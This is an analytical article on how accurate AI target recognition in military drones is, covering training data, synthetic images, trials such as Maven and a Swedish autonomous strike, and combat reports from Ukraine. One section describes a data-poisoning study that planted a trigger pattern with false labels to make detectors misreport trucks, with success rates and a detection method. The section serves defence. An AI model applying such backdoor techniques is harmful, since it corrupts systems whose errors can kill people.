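Counts of civilians, wounded people, decoys and friendly equipment in Ukraine's data are hard to find. Averre and Antoniuk both list tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones among its contents, but mention none of these four groups. They may still appear in the images under other labels. UNITED24 Media describes strike videos in which soldiers jump and drivers swerve to avoid a drone. Some of these videos presumably also show wounded people. If annotators label those people "infantry", the model learns to classify them the same way as soldiers who are still fighting.

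If an inflatable decoy deceives both the pilot and the person who checks the video, it enters the training data as a real tank, and the model learns to classify it as one. Friendly vehicles may be missing from the data altogether. Ukrainian crews film strikes on Russian equipment, so a model trained only on that footage has no examples of Ukrainian T-72s and cannot learn that a T-72 may be Ukrainian.

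According to CSIS, the Ukrainian company ZIR trained its targeting software on open-source data, and the software's object classes include civilian cars and minivans. CSIS does not say how often the software tells these apart from military vehicles.

### How researchers make synthetic images

To make a synthetic image, a designer places a 3D model of a vehicle in a virtual scene and chooses the camera angle, distance, lighting and paint. Software then renders the picture. Because the scene already contains the vehicle's position, the software can also draw an exact box around the vehicle without extra work. A designer can produce thousands of labelled images from one tank model, including views from directly overhead that photographs of tanks rarely provide.

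Generative models can produce images without a 3D model. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the image matches a written description. Models trained on general photographs learn little about particular military vehicles, so researchers first have to train them further on some examples.

In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) adapted the diffusion model FLUX to 15 types of military vehicle, using either 8 or 24 real photographs of each. They generated 150 new images per type. Another program drew boxes around the vehicles, and the class label was the type the researchers had asked the model to generate.

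FLUX often did not follow instructions about viewpoint. When the description specified a partly hidden vehicle seen from an angle, it tended to produce a clear view from the front or slightly to one side. The team therefore made a second set of images, using outlines from rendered 3D models to fix the vehicle's shape and position and FLUX to fill in the surface and background.

### Synthetic, real and mixed training

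Fokkinga and colleagues trained the same transformer detector on different combinations of these images and tested it on 449 real photographs. The table gives AP at an IoU of 0.5, averaged over three training runs. The detector trained only on rendered images has the same score in both columns because its training included no photographs.

| Training images | 8 photographs per type | 24 photographs per type |
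|---|---|---|
| Rendered only | 26.6% | 26.6% |
| Generated only | 48.8% | 57.7% |
| Generated with outlines only | 52.9% | 55.8% |
| Real only | 62.9% | 83.1% |
| Real and generated | 70.9% | 85.9% |
| Real and generated with outlines | 76.0% | 88.2% |
| Real and rendered | 77.8% | 87.9% |
| Real, rendered and generated with outlines | 82.7% | 89.3% |

Training on 120 real photographs scored 36 points higher than training on 2,250 rendered images. Adding rendered images to the real photographs raised the score by 15 points with 8 photographs per vehicle type and by 5 points with 24. The best mixture with 8 photographs per type did about as well as 24 photographs alone, so the rendered images made up for 16 missing photographs of each type. Differences of about a point near the bottom of the last column may be due to chance.

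The "generated only" scores still depend on real photographs, because FLUX was trained on them. The test also favoured the real images, because both the training and the test photographs came from the web and most show large vehicles at close range. Fokkinga and colleagues suggest that FLUX's tendency to generate frontal close-ups suited this test. On drone footage, the same tendency could reduce accuracy, and rendered overhead views might be more useful. All 15 vehicle types were military, so the scores don't show whether synthetic images reduce false alarms on civilian vehicles.

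Synthetic thermal images produced a similar result. In *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to find small airborne drones from the ground. YOLO and transformer detectors scored lower when trained on 20,000 synthetic images than on 100 real ones. The exception was Faster R-CNN, which scored only 1.2% with the real images alone. Training on the synthetic images first and the 100 real ones afterwards improved every detector. The best scored 71.3% under the stricter AP, or 72.3% when the researchers also added pictures of birds.

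The pattern also holds for civilian objects. In *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025), Faster R-CNN detectors trained on up to 500 synthetic images of pallets did at best slightly better than one trained on a tenth of the study's 160 real photographs. Mixing synthetic and real images reduced the number of real photographs needed.

Adding synthetic images to real ones usually makes the training set larger, so part of any improvement may come from the number of images rather than their type. *Synthetic-to-Real Imagery Substitution and Augmentation for Multispectral Landmine Detection* (2026) controls for this by keeping all sixteen training sets the same size and replacing real images with synthetic ones in fixed steps. The 70/30 mixture, for example, contains 7,529 real and 3,227 synthetic images. A comparable experiment with drone footage of military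 vehicles would show how much real footage developers can safely replace.

### Why synthetic images fall short

Synthetic images can differ from real ones in the objects, the background, the lighting and the camera. Liiv and colleagues measured some of these differences in thermal images. The sharpness of temperature changes varied more than four times as much within real drones as within synthetic ones, which were too evenly warm. But the synthetic backgrounds had more texture than real thermal scenes, where ground and plants are often nearly the same temperature. The synthetic images also did not reproduce the way real cameras rescale contrast from scene to scene.

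Making synthetic images more varied sometimes helps more than making them more realistic. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies with this result. If a developer varies the paint, light, angle and background widely enough, the network may process a real scene as one more variation. But nobody can list every variation in advance, so the gap between synthetic and real images may never close completely.

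Hofmeijer and colleagues call it an open question why a few real images help so much. One explanation is that a detector trained on rendered tanks learns to rely on an artefact of the rendering, such as unusually clean edges, until it is also trained on real photographs of tanks without that feature. Another study in the review found that detectors trained on real and synthetic images differ mainly in their later layers, which combine simple features into whole objects. A small set of photographs might be enough to correct those layers without retraining the rest.

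Designers could also use synthetic images to supply the people and objects that strike footage leaves out, such as wounded soldiers, decoys or friendly vehicles, in any number. The detector would still learn only the poses and designs the designers had thought of. Hofmeijer and colleagues note that researchers have rarely used synthetic images to test object detectors on rare or safety-critical situations.

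### Poisoned training data

An opponent who can alter the training data may be able to plant errors in a model before it reaches a drone, an attack called poisoning. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies can collect training images from social media as well as from their own operations. Public images are probably easier to tamper with than video inside the ministry's protected platform.

In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) tested one such attack on 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They blended a small square pattern into some of the training images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck", to train the model to call anything near the pattern a truck. An attacker could then place the pattern beside a real object to make the drone misclassify it.

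The table gives the range of results over nine pattern sizes. The success rate is the share of attempts in which the model wrongly reported a truck. F1, which combines precision and recall, was measured on unaltered test images.

| Share of images poisoned | YOLOv10 success rate | YOLOv10 F1 | YOLOv3 success rate | YOLOv3 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.9% | – | 94.2% |
| 20% | 5–10% | 88–92% | Not tested | Not tested |
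| 30% | 17–39% | 80–86% | 17–29% | 77–86% |
| 40% | 37–50% | 65–77% | 35–52% | 62–75% |

The attack needed a lot of poisoned data. With enough to succeed about half the time, the model became visibly worse on ordinary images, which a developer with a correctly labelled test set would probably notice. The models also misclassified many objects in unaltered images as trucks, often at a rate similar to that in altered images, so the false labels may have done more harm than the pattern. Attacks that leave the labels correct and change the images only subtly would be harder to notice, but researchers have developed them mainly for models that classify whole images.

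The team's detection method, AutoDetect, uses a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The network was trained on ordinary photographs, so it rebuilds unfamiliar patterns badly. AutoDetect averages the error over small squares of the image and flags the image if any square's average exceeds a threshold. On the military images, its AUROC was 94%, compared with 50% for guessing.

AutoDetect barely detected patterns of 10 or 15 pixels a side, though, and the most successful attack on YOLOv10 at a 30% poisoning rate used a 10-pixel pattern. AutoDetect also analyses only the image, so it would not detect a tank labelled as a truck. A developer would still have to check a sample of labels by hand. The experiment inserted every pattern digitally and used mostly ground-level images, so its success rates may not apply to printed patterns filmed from drones.

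### How models age

A model can lose accuracy when the battlefield no longer matches its training images. In 2022 the Avengers team trained its first models on video from fixed cameras beside Ukrainian roads. According to CSIS, the models became less useful when Russian forces withdrew from the north and their vehicles stopped moving freely along most roads. The decline came mainly from the change in camera position, since the new drone footage showed vehicles from other angles and at other sizes.

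Equipment changes too. DroneXL reports that Russia has added rear-facing infrared spotlights to Shaheds to blind thermal cameras and has armed some attack drones with air-to-air missiles. Interception videos recorded before these changes do not show the new versions, so crews have to film the modified drones before annotators can label the images and engineers can retrain, test and install the model.

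Measurements of how quickly recognition models become outdated are hard to find. Developers could measure this by testing an unchanged model each month on newly labelled footage. Suppose a model finds 80% of vehicles that look as they did in training but only 50% of those with a new type of protective cage, and crews fit the cage to another 5% of all vehicles each month. After six months, 30% of vehicles have cages and the model's overall recall has fallen to 71%, although it is still 80% on the original test images.

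## Military trials and comparisons with human observers

A field trial tests a whole system in the day's weather, with a camera on a vibrating aircraft and software that has to act on what it detects. Armed forces and their suppliers publish little about such trials, usually just a percentage that an official mentions in a speech or a statement that the weapon hit its target.

### The Air Force missile test

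In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received sensor data on one surface-to-surface missile seen at an angle, then data from another sensor used to look for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence was 90%.

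The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result doesn't show which change lowered the score. Simpson blamed the training data. He did not give the type of sensor or the number of images, or say whether "right" meant missiles found or correct labels. Katie Livingstone, writing in Air Force Times in 2026, describes the 25% as a score "in real conditions", but Simpson mentioned only data from a second sensor, which may not have come from a field trial.

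A drone's viewing angle changes during an attack. From a height of 100 m, the camera looks down at 10 degrees on a target 570 m away horizontally and at 45 degrees on one 100 m away. A model trained only on oblique views could therefore become less accurate as the drone approaches, even though the target looks bigger in the picture. If the model's confidence scores stayed near 90%, as they did in the Air Force test, a confidence threshold would not catch the decline.

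### Maven and human analysts

The most direct published comparison of software with people comes from Maven, a Pentagon programme that began around 2017 and uses computer vision to find military equipment in imagery. According to Pentagon figures published by Bloomberg in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Livingstone adds that Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

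*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes Maven as a system that combines satellite pictures and video with radar, infrared and location data, then outlines possible targets on a map for people to review. Maven is not an onboard drone model, and its scores cannot be converted into error rates for a compact model that has only a drone's camera.

Even the Maven figures are incomplete. They imply that the software gets 40 of every 100 objects wrong and analysts get 16 wrong, but they exclude false alarms and include no human score for bad weather. Analysts presumably do worse in snow and cloud too, so the gap there could be wider or narrower than the overall 24 points.

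Maven's errors were partly due to its training data, which came disproportionately from deserts. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that the algorithms performed poorly in Ukrainian snow and on Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Training one algorithm could take 10,000 labelled images. The programme kept about two dozen of more than 1,500 algorithms for use in Ukraine.

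The benefit of combining analysts and software depends on who searches the images. Suppose the analysts' 84% and the software's 60% are both recall, and the two make their mistakes independently. If both search all the images, at least one of them finds 94 of every 100 targets. If the analysts check only what the software flags, they confirm 84% of the 60 targets it found, or about 50, which is fewer than either would find alone.

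Newer accuracy figures for Maven are hard to find, and recent accounts mostly concern speed. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that 20 people using Maven matched or outperformed a 2003 targeting cell of 2,000. According to GZERO Media (2026), the Maven Smart System, the platform that combines the programme's data, went from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after it gained large language models. Manson warns there that people are losing the ability to check results at this pace. If 20 people divided 5,000 targets among themselves over a twelve-hour shift, each person would have less than three minutes per target.

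The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the American government, took over production of Maven's computer vision models in 2022, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says Maven has helped with objectives that include improving accuracy "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". This wording does not make clear whether the models have reached that level or, if they have, on what images.

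The agency has also started a 90-day process to accredit companies' computer vision models, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026). The models are trained on satellite, aerial and drone images. If the agency published the scores and test conditions, outsiders could compare models on official military tasks, which they cannot do with the 2024 percentages.

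### The Swedish strike demonstration

In January 2026 a small drone in Sweden selected and struck a target without human approval. The press first reported the strike that September. The recognition software came from Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company in NATO's DIANA programme for defence start-ups. According to 24 Канал's *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами* (2026), Scaleout also takes part in ALMA, a project of the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors to build cheap autonomous attack drones.

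InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026) describes a test flight over a snow-covered range. The drone detected several objects, rated an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had set the limits of the mission and started it with a button. A pilot stood by but did not intervene. Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by humans. The radio link stayed up throughout, so the demonstration did not show how the drone would behave if jamming cut the link.

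Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) gives the technical details of what appears to be the same demonstration. The drone ran YOLOv8n on a Jetson Orin Nano, both of which the benchmark studies also used. The temperature was −18°C, and heavy fog "challenged our object detection models". Processing a frame took about 30 milliseconds, during which a drone flying at 20 m/s travels 60 cm. Estimates of the target's position from single frames were off by 0.5% to 5%, and averaging many of them reduced the error to 1 or 2 m.

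These figures measure speed and positioning. Scaleout does not report recall, precision, the number of false alarms or how much the fog reduced detection. It lists three target types: a missile launcher vehicle, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. The armoured engineering vehicle that was hit is not one of these. It may have stood in for one of them, or the model may have misclassified it. Without the label the software assigned, the hit does not establish that it recognised the vehicle correctly.

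A wrong label also affects the position estimate, because the software calculates an object's distance from the known size of its class and its size in the image. If the software labels a 5 m car as a 10 m launcher, it will place the car at 300 m when it is really at 150 m. As the drone flew closer, the parked car's estimated position would drift towards the drone. A developer could use this drift as a warning that the label is wrong.

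The software then ranks its detections with a weighted formula and passes the highest-ranked one to the guidance system. One detection will rank highest even if all of them are false, so the system needs a separate rule for when not to attack.

Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026) describes a Scaleout demonstration in which the screen showed a military vehicle's designation with an identification probability of 89%. This figure was the model's confidence score for one object, not a measure of its accuracy. The Air Force program's confidence was almost the same when the program was wrong three times in four.

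BAE's press release on the three-day event did not mention the hit, according to InternetUA. The published evidence is therefore the developer's own article and press reports about a single strike.

### What a few hits can prove

Two other demonstrations involved several drones. In Florida, one operator used software from the company Auterion to guide three armed drones, which hit three separate targets at the same time, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026). In Wales, eight quadcopters picked their own targets and a human gave the order to strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026). That person could have rejected a target the software chose wrongly, and a count of hits would not include the error.

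Even if every hit in such a demonstration followed a correct choice by the software, a few hits would be weak evidence of reliability. A system that chooses correctly with probability p makes n correct choices in a row with probability pⁿ. With a success rate of only 37%, it would get three out of three about 5% of the time. The table gives the lowest success rate that remains plausible after a run without errors, at the 95% confidence level.

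| Correct choices in a row | Lowest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 299 | 99% |

The calculation assumes that the choices are independent, which repeated passes over the same vehicle would not be.

### The human standard

The 84% in the Maven comparison is a score for analysts, who work under different conditions from drone pilots. An FPV pilot may have a few seconds of noisy analogue video, while an analyst can enlarge a satellite image and look again. Even with clear, close pictures, the well-trained observers in Vollmerhausen and Jacobs's experiments misidentified about one vehicle in ten. A pilot looking at a blurred vehicle 20 pixels long would probably do worse, though this is inferred from the optics rather than measured.

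People, like detectors, can miss fewer targets by accepting more false alarms. In Doull and colleagues' test, the software raised six times as many false alarms in thermal images as the human analysts did, which comparing recall alone would have hidden. To compare pilots fairly with an onboard model, testers would show both the same drone video, allow both the same time, and count misses and false alarms separately. Beating a pilot on such a test would not settle whether an autonomous attack was lawful.

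People also select the wrong target for reasons other than misidentifying an object. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, an American cruise missile struck a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. Livingstone cites accounts that US Central Command drew up the coordinates from outdated intelligence, and also cites former military officials who blamed people rather than AI.

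If those accounts are right, the strike resulted from a faulty record of what the building was used for. A vision model that correctly labelled it as a building would have made no error on a recognition test, but it would not have prevented the strike. A single strike also cannot show how often misidentification kills civilians compared with outdated intelligence. To establish that, investigators would have to sort a large number of strikes by cause.

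### Known targets and cooperative conditions

Targets in trials are often easy to recognise. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which an AI program scanned satellite images of an Army base in North Carolina and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The exercise tested the chain from image to launcher, but one tank on a friendly base is a weak test of recognition. In Ukraine, Maven had trouble with tanks that were in snow or had lost their turrets.

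The other objects on the range matter as much as the targets. If a range holds three vehicles and all are valid targets, a drone that picks one at random will be right every time. Scaleout's three target types are all military. A trial would have to include civilian trucks, tractors and empty ground to show whether the software can avoid selecting things that are not targets. Developers who know which vehicles will be there can also train the software on them, and companies are more likely to publicise a hit than a failed flight.

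Trials can also understate a system's reliability. The Air Force program was tested on an angle missing from its training data, and training on footage from that angle might have raised its score considerably. Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, argues that updating models within a day would give an army a lasting advantage. 24 Канал reports, without accuracy figures, that a model trained for the desert can be adapted to a city in that time. Testers may also choose worse weather than a commander would, since a unit that can wait for fog to lift does not have to accept the error rate measured in fog.

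## Reports from combat in Ukraine and elsewhere

Combat exposes a recognition model to camouflage, jamming, bad weather and cheap cameras at once. It also produces the least systematic evidence, because nobody at the front records the targets the software missed, so the value of a report depends a good deal on who made it.

Wreckage is the most solid evidence, since a reporter can photograph a part and ask its manufacturer to identify it. It can show what a drone carried and, if the drone's memory survives, what targets its developers wanted it to find, but not how often it found them. Soldiers see many flights and have no product to sell, but they usually speak from memory and often anonymously. Officials have access to strike records but publish little from them. Developers know their own software best but have the clearest reason to praise it, so they are easier to believe when they admit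 a weakness. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Kyiv Independent that marketing may drive much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

### Four kinds of figure

Published figures from the front measure four things: hit rate (the share of drones that reach their targets), lock-on range (the distance from which software can begin to follow an object), the model's confidence scores, and its recognition accuracy. One type of drone could have a hit rate of 80%, a lock-on range of 1 km and a typical confidence score of 85%, yet find only 45% of the targets it flies over.

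| Figure | Who gave it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m, later 1 km | CSIS, from interviews with officials and manufacturers | Recognition or lock-on range |
| 10–20%, later 70–80% | CSIS, from the same interviews | Hit rate |
| 20%, later 80% | Founder of The Fourth Law | Hit rate in one brigade |
| Less than half | Director of Aero Center | Share of targets that automatic targeting captures |
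| "Over 80% certainty" | Founder of Lancelot Systems | Confidence score |

Only the Aero Center figure comes close to recognition accuracy, and it is a rough estimate without a count behind it.

### Recognition ranges

CSIS reports that target recognition ranges grew from 300 m to an average of 1 km in combat, and to as much as 2 km in the best conditions. It does not specify the lens, the type of target or the share of targets recognised at those distances. It also treats recognition and lock-on as nearly the same thing. A tracker can lock on to a dark patch at 1 km without distinguishing a tank from a tractor, so a longer lock-on range need not mean better recognition.

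With a 40-degree lens, a tank at 1 km covers too few pixels in the 640-pixel example camera to be recognised. With a 10-degree lens, the tank is about 8 pixels high, just meeting Johnson's minimum for recognition. Recognition at 1 km is therefore possible with a narrow lens or a sharper sensor, but not with every cheap FPV camera. An AI programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, known as "Jack", told Euromaidan Press that detection becomes much less reliable when a target covers only a few pixels.

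The Ukrainian company ZIR says its module detects and locks on to targets at a distance of 1 km. According to CSIS, the targets include infantry as well as tanks. A standing person at that distance would be less than two pixels wide even through the 10-degree lens, so the 1 km figure probably applies better to vehicles than to people.

A longer lock-on range is still useful in battle. CSIS reports that Russian forces protect important equipment with portable jammers that work within about 200 to 300 m. A drone that can lock on only within 300 m has to do so at the edge of the jammed zone. At 100 km/h, a drone that locks on at 1 km does so about 25 seconds earlier, while the pilot still has a clear picture.

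### Hit rates on targets that pilots chose

Ukrainian operators told CSIS that missions with cheap FPV drones mostly have a success rate of only 10% to 15%, though highly skilled pilots reach 30% to 50%. CSIS says that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. The report also describes this as a three- to fourfold improvement, which fits a starting rate of about 20%, and as a drop from eight or nine drones per target to one or two, which fits about 12%. These are rough estimates by people who fly or sell the drones, and they may count a drone that merely landed within a reasonable distance of the target as a "hit".

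Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that in preliminary results from one brigade, the company's modules raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 20% to 80%. Older trackers followed a set of pixels and could lose a vehicle when a shadow or a line of trees changed its appearance. The Fourth Law's software can recognise the vehicle again afterwards. This is a limited kind of recognition, because the software only has to match the object to one the pilot has already identified.

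Most of the gain in both accounts could come from steps after the pilot chooses a target. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds in the control signal, during which a drone flying at 100 km/h travels 56 to 83 m. Software on the drone avoids that delay and keeps steering when jamming cuts the video. If the pilot has picked a decoy, the software will still steer the drone into it, and the crew may record a hit. If pilots send out 100 drones, ten of them at decoys they believe are real, and 80% of drones hit whatever they are aimed at, eight of the 80 hits will be on decoys.

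Azhnyuk did not say how many flights the figures cover or whether the same pilots flew before and after the new modules were introduced. If the brigade gave the modules to its best crews first, part of the improvement would be due to the crews. A fair comparison would have each crew alternate between drones with and without the module, against similar targets in similar weather.

Guidance software can also fail when the target is already known. The Kyiv Independent describes a test in western Ukraine in which a reconnaissance drone photographed a civilian car from every angle and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone. Light rain blurred the attack drone's camera, and the drone flew off course for about 20 minutes before correcting itself and finding the car. Recognition scores would not include this navigation error.

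### What the models miss

Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are all camouflaged. Matviyuk sells semi-autonomous drones, so this admission is against the company's interest. It is unclear whether "capture" means detecting a target or locking on to it, and the statement does not cover false alarms. Software that found 45% of targets could be useful to a pilot if its detections were nearly always correct, but it could be a nuisance if it also flagged many objects that were not targets.

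The statement is consistent with the experiment by Stein and colleagues, in which camouflage greatly lowered a detector's score even in clear close-ups. It also implies that performance depends on what the enemy is doing. Matviyuk considers automatic targeting effective in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open. Equipment that a defending army has had months to hide is much harder to target, so a hit rate from one phase of the war may not apply to the next. Aero Center leaves the command to strike to the operator.

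An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, speaking anonymously, gave Euromaidan Press a similar account of battlefield tests. The officer's unit had trained a model on plenty of footage of Russian tanks in fields, but it still missed "quite a lot of stuff that people are able to see". The vehicles and surroundings were familiar, so a lack of tank pictures can hardly explain the misses. Small targets, partial cover or poor video are more likely causes. The officer expects the models to improve.

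CSIS, by contrast, says that AI-enabled target recognition detects and classifies targets faster and more accurately than human operators, but it gives no test results. The officer's account is more recent and describes actual tests, so it deserves more weight on accuracy. It could still understate the software's accuracy, because people in such a test can easily notice when the software misses a tank they saw, but may take a tank that only the software found for a false alarm until someone checks.

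Lancelot Systems, a German company that works with Ukraine, has reported a confidence score that readers could easily mistake for an accuracy figure. Its founder, Merlin Hipp, told Euromaidan Press that the company's model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty. When he demonstrated this on a computer, each vehicle on the screen had a percentage above it, which was lower for vehicles in the background and reached 90% for some in the foreground.

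These percentages are scores for individual boxes, like the 89% in Scaleout's demonstration, and the article gives no measured accuracy to compare them with. Lancelot's scores fell with distance, which is at least a good sign, since accuracy should fall too. Hipp expects the next version to match the very best drone pilots but gave no results from a test against them.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

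On July 6, 2026, a group of about six Molniyas, small, cheap fixed-wing drones that Russia builds in large numbers, flew towards Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 km from the front. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, New York Times, 2026) reports that one of them was heading for a petrol station when it crashed into a wall and exploded. *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (DroneXL, 2026) adds that the drone had failed to get around an apartment building and that people were sheltering near the wall. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48.

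Different people established different parts of this account, and outsiders could check only some of them.

| Point | Who established it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had no antennas | Ukrainian investigators | Wreckage from this and other attacks |
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin computer was aboard | Ukrainian investigators | Wreckage; Nvidia recognised the module in photographs of two drones |
| The computer held terrain images and code naming target types | Ukrainian officials | Unencrypted memory, which they say they read |
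| Operators sent the drone to the petrol station | Ukrainian officers and drone experts | Their reconstruction of the flight |
| The drone was heading for propane tanks | Ukrainian officers and drone experts | Inference from the code, which they call "most likely" |
| These were the first documented civilian deaths from such a Russian drone | Kateryna Bondar of CSIS | Knowledge of earlier cases |

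Meduza points out that the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other drones. Nvidia's confirmation therefore establishes that Russia put these computers into drones of this type, but readers have only the investigators' statement that the fatal drone carried one.

The lack of an antenna does not prove that a drone chose its own target, because it could have flown to fixed coordinates. DroneXL argues that such a drone would have no use for a Jetson. However, the terrain images in the memory suggest that the drone could have used one to navigate without satellites, by comparing those images with its camera picture, even if it never classified anything. The code is therefore the crucial evidence, but Ukrainian officials are the only source for it.

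Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, but its specialists had described this kind of drone before anyone died. On July 3, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises the defence minister, reported a Molniya with a camera, an onboard computer and no control antenna. According to DroneXL, Russia began test flights of AI-guided Molniyas in May, after trying automatic target selection for several months on another drone, the V2U. Some V2U flights used only terminal guidance.

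Even if the officials read the code correctly, the code shows only what the drone could look for. Published accounts mention no log of what the model detected in the last seconds of flight. The drone might have locked on to a propane tank before it hit the wall, or still have been searching.

A guidance error and human choices both contributed to the strike. The drone could not fly round a building between it and its destination, and operators had sent it to a petrol station in a city with software trained to find propane tanks. The investigators found no recognition error, and nobody reports that the model mistook a house or a person for a propane tank. If recognition and guidance had both been flawless, the drone would have struck the tanks at the petrol station, perhaps killing more people.

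Local air defence officials told the New York Times that Russia had tested its autonomous drones there mainly on petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices, but they don't know why. Propane tanks may be convenient test targets because they have a standard shape, don't move and aren't camouflaged. If so, success against them would be weak evidence that the drones can recognise hidden military vehicles.

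Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute said that developers had trained the drone in virtual reality to track specific objects. A Russian model trained only in simulation could struggle with real scenes, as did the detector that Fokkinga and colleagues trained only on rendered images, although a propane tank is a simpler shape than a battle tank.

No one can calculate the system's success rate from the damage in the city either. The acting mayor, Regina Kharchenko, told CNN that Russian drones had hit petrol stations 54 times in the 24 days to July 27 and killed four people. That count does not separate autonomous drones from piloted ones, and it leaves out drones that missed. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, thinks the Russians are looking for the system's mistakes in order to correct them, so the version that flew in July may already be out of date.

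Investigators have found the same Nvidia module in the V2U, a version of the Shahed attack drone and the S-71M cruise missile. This is reliable evidence that Russia has put suitable hardware in several weapons, but it does not establish that all of them select their own targets, since such a module can also be used for navigation or terminal guidance.

### Other attacks without human approval

In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026), Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's newly ousted defence minister, said that Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses its targets with no radio link to a pilot, in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea. The drone was not yet in mass production. Fedorov did not say what the drones attacked, how many flew or how many selected the right object. As a former minister, he was in a position to know that the tests took place,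 but he is also a leading advocate of robotic warfare and named this weapon among the technologies whose makers would be attractive employers. According to Meduza, no deaths from these tests have been reported.

The choice of Crimea is notable because the Kyiv Independent had earlier reported that Ukraine would not soon let its long-range drones pick targets, since they spend so much time over Russian cities. Crimea has cities too, and the published accounts do not describe how Ukraine confined the drones to military areas. Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* (2026) reports that Ukrainian officers still say people decide on the use of lethal force. That could be consistent with the tests if they are rare exceptions, but outsiders cannot tell from the official position alone how a particular strike took place.

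A still earlier case has weaker support because it rests on one developer's word. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) recounts drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy's claim that ten drones cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard software and killed Russian soldiers in a test near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. The claim became public two years later, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Even if it is true, the deaths would not show how many wrong objects the drones selected or how many soldiers they overlooked.

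Small Wars Journal warns that drones with little or no data link may leave no video or operator log. Without these records, it is hard to investigate a wrongful attack. The army that launched the drones also cannot learn their error rate, because its crews have to guess whether each one hit a truck, a decoy or a barn. The Zaporizhzhia drones left unusually good evidence because some did not explode and their memory was unencrypted. Investigators may learn less from the next model if Russia encrypts its memory, as Ukrainian firms already do with their own drones.

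### Interceptors against the sky

Recognition software has an easier task on interceptor drones, which ram other drones or explode beside them, because the sky behind the target contains no trees, sheds or parked cars. Ukraine also closed its airspace to civilian flights in 2022, so the main objects that could cause a false alarm are birds, clouds and Ukraine's own drones. The target is still small, since a Shahed has a wingspan of about 2.5 m and at 300 m is only about seven pixels wide in the example camera's image.

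That advantage depends on where the interceptor flies. If it looks down on a Shahed over a city, the background is as cluttered as it is for an attack drone. In thermal experiments by Lenhard and colleagues, a model missed far more drones in urban scenes than over water. An interceptor also has less time, because the newer jet-powered Shaheds are fast and some Russian drones now manoeuvre to avoid pursuit. The Kyiv Independent reports the argument that software suits this work because it can react to a turn or a gust of wind faster than a pilot watching delayed video. This argument concerns guidance, so it applies even if a person identifies every Shahed.

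Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that most Ukrainian interceptors still relied on pilots and lacked AI, unlike the Merops interceptor from a company owned by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. SkyFall's training on videos of real interceptions suggests that this is changing. But until it is clear how many interceptors used recognition software, the number of Shaheds they destroy cannot show how well that software works.

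### Maven in Somalia

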